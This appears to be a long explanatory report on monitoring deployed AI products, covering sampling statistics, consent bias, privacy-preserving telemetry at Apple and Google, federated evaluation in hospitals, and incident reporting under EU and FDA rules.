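The AI recognised 97.0% of severe cases as severe and correctly cleared 96.4% of the others. The 95% range is wider for the severe cases (92.6% to 99.2%) than for the others (95.7% to 97.0%) because only 146 of the 4,537 images showed severe disease. The four cases the AI graded too low still led to a referral, so none of the 146 patients went without one. By the rule of three, zero missed referrals in 146 cases excludes a miss rate above about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 severe cases, so the sample is still consistent with about 450 missed cases.

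A single quarter's sample is much weaker evidence because it contained, on average, only about eight of the 146 severe cases. If the AI's detection rate fell from 97% to 90%, there would still be a 43% chance that it detected all eight. The sample was large enough to judge the system over four and a half years, but too small to reveal a decline quickly.

Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked for the companies, also included only images on which all three specialists agreed. This gives each image a firm correct answer but leaves out the images experts find difficult. Those are probably difficult for the AI too, so its real accuracy may be lower.

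### Does the sample fit the claim?

The formulas above cover only the luck of the draw. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe other ways in which accurate operating data can fail to support a claim about performance. Their case study is automated driving, but the same problems apply to a home camera:

- The measure may not match the ability in question. Owners' corrections show which mistakes annoyed people enough to report them, and few owners would correct a missed cat.
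- The exposure may be undefined. Errors per clip and errors per home can rank two camera models differently.
- The conditions may be too narrow. A sample from German homes in winter doesn't support a claim about Spanish homes in summer.
- The recording may be uneven. If cameras with weak Wi-Fi fail to upload, the sample leaves them out.
- The maker usually controls the data and chooses the comparison, so outsiders can't check the result.

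Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and working out what evidence it requires, ideally before the product goes on sale, because the maker may otherwise lack data it can't recover. For example, if the first cameras never counted their clips, nobody can calculate their error rate five years later.

This advice is sound but hard to enforce. Lin and colleagues give it in a position paper with no new measurements. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions behind a claim, but don't specify how large a mismatch has to be before the claim fails. A maker can calculate that threshold for ordinary sampling error.

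### When most owners refuse

Uploading clips from European homes generally requires the owner's consent, so the maker can sample only homes whose owners agree. Suppose 30% of owners consent and their cameras get 1% of labels wrong, while the other 70% of owners' cameras get 3% wrong. If all the cameras are equally busy, the true error rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 3%, or 2.4%. A sample of 9,500 clips from consenting homes would give about 1%, with a margin of error of 0.2 points. Sampling a million clips would shrink the margin, but the estimate would still be about 1.4 points too low.

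The bias equals the share of owners who refused multiplied by the difference between the two groups' error rates, here 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points. If 90% had consented and each group's error rate had stayed the same, the bias would have been only 0.2 points. The maker can't measure the difference because it has no data on the owners who refused. None or all of their labels could be wrong, or any share in between, so the fleet's error rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 70.3%.

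The bias could also go the other way, because owners whose cameras work badly may be more eager to share clips in the hope that the maker will fix the problem. Hard evidence on which effect is larger in household AI products seems scarce.

If the maker knows why the groups differ, it can correct the estimate. Suppose new cameras get 0.75% of labels wrong and old ones 3.25%. Suppose also that 90% of consenting owners have a new camera, but only 10% of the others do. This gives the rates of 1% and 3% above. The maker knows from its sales records that 34% of the fleet is new, so it can weight its sample to match and get an estimated error rate of 2.4% for the whole fleet.

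Weighting by hardware version works only if, among units with the same kind of camera, the error rate is the same whether the owner consents or refuses. Sales records don't show whose hallway is dark or who has three large dogs. If people with cluttered, badly lit homes are less willing to let strangers see them, the weighting won't remove the bias.

The maker could therefore offer money to a random selection of the owners who refused, or ask them for much less, such as 20 clips they have viewed and approved. If a third accept and their cameras get 3% wrong, the maker knows that its original figure was too low. It still knows nothing about the owners who refused twice, and owners who pick their own clips may leave out the embarrassing ones.

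### Rare harms and small groups

A margin of 0.2 points is too wide to measure a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, such as a garage door closing on something its camera missed. To estimate a rare rate p to within a fifth of its value, the maker must check about 96/p uses, which is 9.6 million closings in this example. If the maker checks 9,500 closings and finds no failures, it can rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,200.

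Combining triggers with random checks doesn't solve this, because the maker can still learn almost nothing about the failures that the triggers miss. Suppose 100,000 doors close ten million times in ten days and fail about 100 times, and a force sensor in the motor flags 90 of the failures. If the maker also checks one in 1,000 of the other closings, it has about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten missed failures. If it does find one, it will estimate that the sensor missed 1,000 failures instead of ten.

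In the laboratory, researchers can make rare failures more common and correct for it afterwards. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a language model's weights so that it produces the unwanted behaviour more often. They then multiply each case's count by its original probability divided by its new one, so a case made ten times as likely counts as a tenth. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion. The method measures only the risk from randomness in the model's own actions. If a garage door fails because a child is wearing a dark coat at dusk, the maker would have to know how often children in dark coats stand under garage doors at that hour.

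An average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the camera fails to recognise people in wheelchairs 10% of the time, and they appear in 1% of clips. These failures raise the overall error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of a 9,500-clip sample. That sample would contain about 95 clips of wheelchair users, enough to suggest a problem but not to measure it well. For a margin of error of two percentage points, the maker needs about 860 such clips, and it will probably have to recruit wheelchair users to get them.

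The maker also has to know which groups to look at. Dolin and colleagues propose searching for the group above a minimum size whose accuracy has fallen the most, and list this as an open problem. With 50 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the maker should expect two or three alarms even if nothing has changed, so it has to check each flagged group again on new clips.

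## Can devices report totals without handing over their records?

A maker can learn how many of its devices have a fault without learning which ones, and Apple and Google already collect statistics from phones this way. If each device has to disguise its own answer, a total for a million devices can easily be wrong by a thousand. Cryptography or sealed hardware can reduce the error to one or two devices. With any of these methods, the maker gets answers only to the questions it asked and can't trace a fault to a particular device.

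Suppose 500 home cameras in a fleet of a million have moisture behind the lens. Each camera can detect this from the sharpness of its picture, so it only has to report yes or no. Few owners would mind the maker knowing this, but they might mind it knowing the answers to other yes-or-no questions, such as whether the camera filmed a child today. The same methods work for both kinds of question.

### Answers disguised on the device

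In randomised response, each camera sends its true answer with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much the answer reveals. If ε is 0, the camera is equally likely to send either answer, so the answer reveals nothing. If ε is 1, the camera sends its true answer 73% of the time. A "yes" is then only weak evidence of a fault, because a healthy camera also sends one 27% of the time.

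This satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one person. For any two possible truths x and x′ and any answer y, the method A must satisfy

Pr[A(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) = y]

An observer's odds that a given camera has a wet lens can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 1, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 23%. The privacy blogger Ted shows in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that if ε is 7, the same suspicion can rise to more than 99%.

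The maker can estimate the number of wet lenses because it knows how many false answers to expect. If p is the probability of a true answer and n the number of cameras, then

estimated number = (yes answers − n(1−p)) / (2p−1)

A healthy fleet of a million cameras would send about 268,900 yes answers, with a standard deviation of 443 due to chance. The 500 wet lenses add only 231. Dividing the standard deviation by 2p−1, which is 0.46, gives a standard error of about 960 cameras in the estimated number of wet lenses, so the fault is too small to detect. It would have to affect roughly 2,000 cameras to stand out.

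If the maker asked every day and the cameras disguised their answers anew each time, the average over 30 days would have a standard error of 175, probably small enough to detect the 500 wet lenses. But the ε values of repeated answers add up. After a month, each household's total would be 30, which guarantees practically no privacy if somebody can link the household's answers.

### Noise added once to the exact total

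If someone can compute the exact total, the noise added to it only has to hide the presence of one camera, which changes the total by at most 1 however large the fleet is. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. When ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 cameras, and the published figure is within three cameras of the true total 95% of the time.

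| ε | A 10% suspicion can rise to | Standard error, each camera disguises its answer | Standard error, noise added once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 1,980 cameras | 2.8 cameras |
| 1 | 23% | 960 cameras | 1.4 cameras |
| 4 | 86% | 138 cameras | 0.4 cameras |
| 8 | 99.7% | 18 cameras | 0.2 cameras |

The noise must be larger when a camera can contribute more than 1. If each camera reports its daily number of errors and the maker caps this at 50, the noise must be 50 times as large, with a standard deviation of 71 errors. This is still small for a fleet of a million. The cap distorts the total more than the noise does, because a camera with 400 errors counts as having 50. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can set such caps automatically, at about the 83rd percentile of what the uploads contain.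 This makes sense for measuring typical use, but it lowers the figures of the worst units, which matter most in monitoring. A maker could instead count the cameras with more than 50 errors.

This accuracy requires trusting someone to compute the exact total. If the maker does it on an ordinary server, its staff could read every answer before adding the noise.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets a server add up numbers it can't read. Suppose three cameras have counted 4, 0 and 7 errors. Each pair agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99, which one camera adds to its count and the other subtracts. The arithmetic wraps around, so 99 plus 1 is 0.

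| Camera | Errors | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 52 + 17 | 73 |
| B | 0 | − 52 + 88 | 36 |
| C | 7 | − 17 − 88 | 2 |

The numbers sent add up to 111. Counting restarts at 0 after 99, so this becomes 11, the correct total. Each number by itself is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing to the server.

If camera C loses its connection before it sends its number, its masks don't cancel, and the total for the other two comes out as 9 instead of 4. The remaining cameras then have to stay online for further rounds to help remove the leftover masks. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that this requirement has limited the use of secure aggregation. Their new method at Google needs only one message from each phone. The server adds the answers while they are still encrypted, and small committees of phones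 hold the hints that unlock only the sum.

Masks hide the individual answers but not the total. A dishonest maker could add up the answers from one real camera and 999 fake ones that all report zero, and the total would be the real camera's answer. The system therefore still has to add noise to the total before anyone sees it.

### Hardware that runs only approved code

Confidential computing uses processors that keep part of their memory encrypted, so that even the server's operator can't read it. The processor can also issue a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Cheu and colleagues use this as follows:

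1. The phone checks that the service in charge of the encryption keys runs software listed in a public log.
2. It encrypts its data and attaches a policy that names the programs allowed to process them and sets limits such as ε.
3. The key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs.
4. The programs add up the data, add the noise and release only the result.

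The key service also records how many times a program has used each upload. Without this record, the operator could repeat the calculation many times and average out the noise. The service keeps the record and the keys in the same memory, so restarting it to erase the record would also erase the keys.

The phone's owner now has to trust the hardware. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's manufacturer doesn't collude with the company running the service. They also acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted messages or the pattern of a program's memory use. Researchers regularly find new leaks of this kind, which is why Gascón and Raykova run secure aggregation inside the sealed hardware. An attacker who broke into the hardware would then find only encrypted answers until the system had added them up.

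Google is applying this combination to Android's SafetyCore, which supports features that warn people about unwanted content. The engineers want to know how often the warnings are right. Gascón and Raykova don't report a value for ε or any results, and they don't explain how a phone would determine whether a warning was right.

### Apple's private telemetry

Apple's first approach was to have each device disguise its data before sending it. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a system that covered hundreds of millions of users in 2017, all of whom had agreed to share data. When someone types an emoji, the phone encodes it as a row of 1,024 bits with a single 1. With the privacy parameter ε set to 4, the phone then flips each bit with a probability of 12%, so the true 1 is hidden among about 120 false ones. Apple's server combines the rows from many phones to estimate how popular each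 of 2,600 emojis is.

Phones can also send a single bit to save data, flipping it with probability 1/(e^ε+1), or 1.8% if ε is 4. Apple used this version to find which of 250,000 websites drain the battery or use too much memory. The worst were mostly video, shopping and news sites. This is effectively fleet monitoring, since it locates the cause of a fault without identifying any phone that had it.

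Apple also searched for common words missing from its dictionary. Along with slang and celebrities' names, it found "lov", "th" and "kno". People had been accidentally hitting a suggestion above the keyboard, which ended the word one letter early. An open-ended search like this can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, as long as the fault is common.

Apple's ε values have drawn criticism from the start. Tang, Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the Mac software for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They found that ε was only 1 or 2 for each item but could total 16 a day across four uses. The total could reach 480 after a month, and there was no lifetime limit.

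Apple later published its settings in *Differential Privacy*, an overview from the time of iOS 11. It gives an ε of 2 or 4 per report, depending on the feature, with one or two reports a day. Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, converts Apple's figures into daily ε totals of 2 to 16 per feature. The highest total is twice the maximum implied by Apple's overview.

Apple's main defence is that it removes identifiers and internet addresses, so it can't link one person's reports. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues, 2023) tested what would happen if someone could link them. It simulated 150,000 users who each sent one disguised emoji a day with Apple's settings, and tried to infer which of six skin tones each user preferred. An attacker who knew each emoji's overall popularity guessed right for 29% of users after a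 week and 64% after six months, compared with 17% by chance. After three months, the attacker made no mistakes about the 5% of users it was most confident about.

These rates depend on how the simulated users behaved, and many had strong preferences. But in a test using real emoji use on Twitter, the attack was also very effective against people who often used emojis with a skin tone. Gadotti and colleagues also point out that Apple's defence relies on people trusting the company to delete the identifiers, although disguising answers on the device is supposed to make such trust unnecessary. If people do trust Apple to do that, it could collect their true emojis without identifiers and get much better statistics.

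The noise was also a problem for Apple. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how the company wanted to know what people photograph at popular places, but could detect only the most prominent patterns. Apple therefore added a form of secure aggregation. Each phone picks one pair of place and subject, such as Central Park and "person", flips some bits, and splits the result into two shares that are meaningless separately. One server adds up the first shares and another adds up the second, and nobody may hold the keys to both servers. The totals can be recovered only by combining the two sums.

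Apple learned the frequencies of 4.5 million such pairs using groups of 150,000 devices. Because no one can see individual reports, one malicious phone could spoil the totals with absurd numbers, so the servers run a cryptographic check that each report is valid. According to Ted's list, the system has an ε of 1, but Apple doesn't specify whether that covers one photo, one day or one person, for example.

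In 2025 Apple extended its private telemetry to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. To learn what people request from Genmoji, which draws custom emojis, Apple queries randomly chosen phones about a particular phrase. Each phone reports whether it has encountered the phrase, but sometimes sends a random answer instead. Apple sets how often this happens so that it can detect a phrase only if hundreds of people use it.

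Whole emails are too long for this method. Apple instead has a language model write many invented emails and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of phones. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports which embedding is closest, with noise added to the report. Apple uses the most frequently chosen emails to test features such as email summaries.

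Apple learns from this what to test, but not whether the summary on somebody's phone was good. A kind of email that only 50 people receive would probably never enter the test set, however badly the model summarised it. Apple gives no value for ε for these uses.

### Google's keyboard and voice recorder

Sealed hardware made Google's search for new words on its Gboard keyboard faster and more private. Previously, each phone disguised its answers before sending them, at an ε of 10 per device per day. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, call this a weak guarantee against a server that looks at individual reports. The search also took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. With sealed hardware, Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, at an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. At that ε, someone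 who is 10% sure of a guess about what a person typed that week can become at most 25% sure after seeing the results.

Google has since used the hardware to analyse free text. Its Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes and summarises recordings, and the developers wanted to know what people record. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that phones upload some encrypted transcripts if their owners have agreed. Inside the sealed hardware, a small language model sorts each transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". Only the totals leave the hardware, with noise added to give an ε of 1.

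Lagzdin and Ramage describe the ε of 1 as protecting a user, but Cheu and colleagues state that the system treats each upload separately. If a phone uploaded one transcript a week, its owner's total ε could reach 52 in a year. Google plans to let its teams set ε per person and per week instead.

The system is still small. Tandon's June 2026 slides, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, give a batch size of up to roughly 100,000 inputs and say that speed and memory constraints make larger models difficult to use. They list automatic rating of the app's output as future work. This would be the most useful addition for monitoring, because a language model in the hardware could compare each summary with its transcript, and Google would learn what share of the summaries were wrong without reading any of them.

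### Clio and conversations held centrally

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues presented in 2024, shows how people use AI by summarising chatbot conversations already on the company's servers. Its design has to protect users' privacy from whoever reads the summaries. Google's Recorder system has to do that and also keep the transcripts from Google.

When a new kind of failure appears, a chatbot's provider can search the conversations it has kept. Recorder's developers can't do this freely, because the policy attached to each upload limits how often programs can use it, and the keys expire. A home camera maker could copy Clio only by first uploading the video, which it was trying to avoid.

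Summaries can also reveal someone's identity, for instance if only one user discusses a particular illness. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) presents a Google method with a formal guarantee against this. It groups similar conversations and extracts keywords from the groups, both with differential privacy, before a language model writes the summaries. Such a guarantee inevitably hides topics that only a few people raise and any failures that affect only them.

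### Hospitals that send scores instead of scans

In federated evaluation, each site tests the AI on its own data and sends only the scores. A hospital could use later diagnoses to check what its scanner's software marked, then report how many tumours there were and how many the software found.

Sites should send counts rather than percentages. If one hospital's software found 95 of 100 tumours and another's found two of four, the counts give a combined detection rate of 93%, while averaging the two percentages gives 72.5%. The maker also sees which hospital has the worse result.

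Small counts threaten privacy, because a report of one missed tumour at a rural clinic may be enough to identify the patient. Adding noise to the count protects the patient but can obscure the result. With an ε of 1, the noise on a count of four missed tumours would have a standard deviation of 1.4. A maker could combine the counts from several small clinics before adding noise, but would then not know which clinic the missed tumours came from.

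The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a research project called "Real-world Monitoring of AI models using Federated Evaluation". The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists it as part of a programme to detect changes in medical AI across hospitals, but does not describe the project's design or results.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes Canadian software, installed at six hospitals, that runs AI models on site so the images never leave. The software logs each model's version, inputs and outputs, and lets doctors rate the results. Four of the hospitals mainly use it to analyse old images. The paper reports monitoring within hospitals, but not the next step of pooling scores across them.

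At the Montreal Heart Institute, doctors rated 638 results in 13 weeks and approved 78% of them. The most common complaint, in 41 cases, was that the model had missed something clinically relevant. The doctors rated only 14.9% of the results, so the approval rate across all results could be from 12% to 97%. Kadoury and colleagues warn that the ratings are not a fair sample, because doctors look more often at cases where something seems wrong.

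A separate study had much better ground truth for one of the platform's models, which uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps. The researchers compared the model's estimates for 207 patients at two centres with ultrasound scans made within seven days. If one patient had weak pumping and another didn't, the model ranked the pair correctly 84% of the time. The hospitals could check the model because they had the ultrasound results on site, but a home camera has nothing comparable to check against.

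### Would people share data for fairness checks?

Checking an AI product for ethnic bias requires knowing each user's ethnicity, but few people want a company to keep such a list. Multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation, can avoid the list by splitting each user's answer about their ethnicity between two organisations.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version. If a person's group has the code 3, a trusted third party draws a random number, say 41, and produces the shares 3 + 41 = 44 and 3 − 41 = −38. It keeps one share and gives the other to the company. Half the sum of the shares is 3, but neither share alone reveals the code. The two organisations then calculate each group's results jointly, without showing each other their shares. The method adds no noise,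 which helps when groups are small.

This approach works only if people take part, so a survey by He and colleagues asked job seekers in European countries about sharing data to check hiring software for bias. The researchers recruited 833 people, including 300 added to make the sample less white, and analysed 795 responses. Participants first saw an illustrated explanation and had to answer three questions about it correctly. They then made five choices, each between two data-sharing schemes and "none of these". The schemes differed in seven features, such as payment, purpose and where the data would be stored. Afterwards, participants ranked the features and rated the options for each on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 100.

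People ranked the method of privacy protection as their top priority and payment as their lowest, but payment had the most influence on their choices. It accounted for 24% of the total influence, compared with 15% for privacy protection.

| Option | Mean acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76 |
| The same, split between organisations | 86 |
| No payment | 40 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |
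| Stored by a research centre | 77 |
| Stored by a specialised company | 57 |
| Checks run by auditors or regulators | 74 |
| Checks run by the software's developer | 64 |

Splitting the data therefore made sharing more acceptable, but who stored the data and whether people were paid each mattered more. A maker that hired another company as the third party would lose much of the benefit. Surprisingly, participants preferred schemes that also collected their qualifications and the hiring decisions to one that collected only demographic data. He et al. suspect people felt a fuller record would do more for fairness.

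The scores are average ratings of imaginary schemes, so an 86 doesn't mean that 86% would share their data. The participants had signed up for paid online surveys, and 74% had a university education. A busy person who gets a request from a vacuum cleaner's app may well decline without reading the explanation of secret shares.

### What a total can't tell the maker

As with upload triggers, somebody has to choose the question in advance. Recorder is more flexible, because its developers can change the language model's instructions often without weakening the privacy guarantee. But they still have to think of asking whether a summary is wrong before the system can count wrong summaries.

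A total also doesn't identify the faulty unit, and differential privacy is designed to prevent anyone from identifying it. The maker can narrow the search by asking for a separate total for each factory. With noise added once, it could learn that about 480 of the 500 wet lenses are in cameras from one factory, and then inspect some cameras from that factory's stock. It can also have each camera warn its own owner. Both methods work for faults the cameras can detect themselves. But if a single garage door injures a child, the total rises by one, which is less than the noise, and the engineers have no record to examine.

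Devices can't count mistakes they don't detect, so even an almost exact sum of their reports can miss most of the errors. The maker could estimate the true number by having people check a sample of clips to find the error rate, then applying that rate to the total use the devices report. However, both figures would leave out owners who refuse to take part.

Finally, outsiders have to trust the maker's totals. An authority that doubts an error rate can't ask for the records behind it, because the maker never had them. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies disclose too little about their settings, and OpenDP, which develops differential privacy tools, notes that few guidelines exist for choosing them. Google's published code and public log let outsiders check how the server processes the uploads, but not whether the phones counted the right thing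 or whether Google published every result. An authority could test the counting by buying 300 cameras, fogging their lenses and checking whether the maker's total rises by about 300.

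## What do incident reports reveal, and what do they miss?

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, and enough similar reports can point to a faulty product or to a group of people it harms. They can't show how often a product fails, because people don't report most failures and reports rarely include figures on use. In the United States, which has the best public evidence, researchers found no reports for most AI medical devices, including half of those later recalled.

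An incident report can describe a problem the maker never asked about, but only if someone notices the problem, suspects the product caused it, and takes the trouble to write.

### Four kinds of report

Reports about a fleet of 2,000 hospital scanners with tumour-marking AI can take four forms.

| Kind of report | Reason for reporting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single report | One serious harm | The software misses a tumour and the patient dies |
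| Periodic summary | A known fault keeps recurring | The maker lists 60 more cases of a bug it has already traced |
| Trend report | Lesser incidents become more frequent | Needless repeat scans rise from 20 to 30 a quarter |
| Pooled public reports | Many people describe similar experiences | Patients with dense breast tissue keep reporting late diagnoses |

A single report gives the most detail, but somebody has to read it. The other three save reading time, and trend reports and pooled reports can also reveal patterns that no single case would show.

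### Serious incidents under the AI Act

EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Agent Liability EU, a legal information site, an incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious damage to someone's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
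- violation of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because AI often causes harm through a person's decision. If the scanner's software misses a tumour, the radiologist trusts the software, and the patient dies as a result, the software has indirectly contributed to the death.

The maker must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the final deadline ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. The maker normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is roughly one that harms people in several member states. A maker that lacks some of the facts by then can send an incomplete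 report first.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries. If the scanner missed more tumours in Black women than in white women, the maker might have to report this as discrimination. But no single patient or doctor would be likely to notice the difference, so the maker would learn of it only if somebody compared error rates.

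In September 2025, the European Commission published a reporting template and draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties in other EU laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted one yet. The delay does little harm for now because Article 73 and the monitoring duty in Article 72 won't cover any systems until the first rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027.

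### Summaries and trends in European device law

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has similar deadlines for serious incidents, but its Article 87 lets a maker replace some individual reports with periodic summaries when similar incidents involve the same device or type of device. The maker must also have found the cause or taken corrective action, unless the incidents are common and well documented. An authority must agree in advance to the format, content and frequency of the summaries.

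Suppose the scanner's software sometimes attaches its marks to the wrong patient's images, which delays treatment. Once the maker has found the bug, the authority would learn little more from 60 separate reports than from one table listing all 60 cases. But a few of those cases may have a different cause, which nobody looks for because the maker has attributed them to the known bug.

Article 88 requires a device's maker to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. Authorities would otherwise never hear of most non-serious incidents.

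Suppose the maker expects 20 needless repeat scans a quarter. If they occur independently, chance alone will produce 30 or more in only about 2% of quarters, so a quarter with 30 would probably count as a significant increase. But if hospitals now use the scanners 50% more, the maker should expect 30, so it can't interpret the trend without data on how much the scanners are used.

The maker also chooses the expected frequency, the observation period and the statistical method, and records them in its surveillance plan. If it had expected 30 repeat scans a quarter, the same result would have looked normal. An authority that wants useful trend reports therefore has to check the plan before the counts.

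### What reports on AI devices contain

American medical device makers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients may choose to report. These reports went into a public database called MAUDE, which the FDA planned to replace in May 2026 with AEMS, a system that also covers drugs, vaccines and food.

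Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the MAUDE reports on 823 AI devices. They found only 943 from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device. Two products accounted for 594 of them. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app had 275.

These two aren't necessarily the worst products, because their makers may report more diligently and the database doesn't show how often people use each device. A product with few reports can also have serious failures. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

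The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). Location matters more for AI than for most devices because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

A count of events by category is a poor guide to what the AI did. Makers classified 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but nothing in either report suggested that the monitor was to blame. In one injury case, a patient's heart analysis had wrongly come back negative, and the company traced the mistake to its analyst rather than the software. Some glucose "malfunctions" were users' errors, such as using expired test strips.

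Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched more widely, looking for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, up to August 2024. They found nothing on 826 of the devices. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903, including 22 of those 826. These public sources would therefore have given no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices, although Ren and colleagues matched reports by name and may have missed some.

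### Why so many devices have no reports

*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists 244 stand-alone AI products with no reports or recalls, including software that looks for cancers and software that prioritizes scans for radiologists to read. The true number of reports is probably not quite zero, since Babic and colleagues found two reports in one of the same product categories.

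Hardian Health considers three explanations for the lack of incident reports: nobody uses these products, they never fail, or nobody reports their failures. It favours the third, which is by far the most plausible. Software with 95% accuracy is wrong in one case out of 20, and radiologists readily describe mistakes they have seen. But reporting takes time, and many radiologists don't know how to do it.

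Another explanation is that many AI errors don't legally count as malfunctions. Babic and colleagues describe a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty. A doctor who sees only one of these patients has nothing to report, because the fault becomes visible only when somebody compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

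### The reports that the public couldn't see

Surgical staplers and other devices without AI show how summary reporting can go wrong. In the late 1990s the FDA received thousands of device reports a month and had about 15 people to review them. Many were nearly identical, and a former official, Larry Kessler, called reading them "mind-numbing". The agency therefore let makers apply for an exemption to report well-known problems in a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, instead of reporting each case separately.

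In 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that spreadsheets covering at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 had gone into an internal database instead of MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

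Medtronic, which owns a large stapler maker, publicly reported about 1,000 problems with its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption from public reporting ended. Someone who knew only the public figures would have thought the staples had become 11 times as dangerous.

The FDA began to close the gap in 2017 by requiring a public companion report with the total number of events in each spreadsheet. It still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports in summary form in the first nine months of 2018, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. In June 2019 it ended the programme and published the old data, which covered 5.7 million incidents, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*.

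Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, defended the original purpose of the exemptions in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He argued that the 108 exemptions granted since 1997 had left the agency's staff more time for new and poorly understood risks. This is a fair defence of using summaries, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret, since the FDA could have published the spreadsheets all along.

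The replacement, the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, began in 2018 and keeps the summaries but makes them public. Makers of eligible devices can report malfunctions once a quarter. They must file a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and type of problem, and state how many malfunctions it covers. They must still report every death and serious injury individually. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 were eligible.

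Even public summaries can mislead. *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports, filed between July 2019 and June 2025, that covered 159,503 adverse events. More than half of the reports were late, and 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 reports, the maker entered "1" as the number of events although the report covered more. These errors hid 11,902 events, or about 28 per report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that the FDA allowed some companies to file incomplete and late information.

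### Are the existing controls enough?

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked how makers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in use. Industry groups told the agency not to create a new system for this, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA pointed out that quality rules already require every device maker to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that makers already review device logs as well as complaints.

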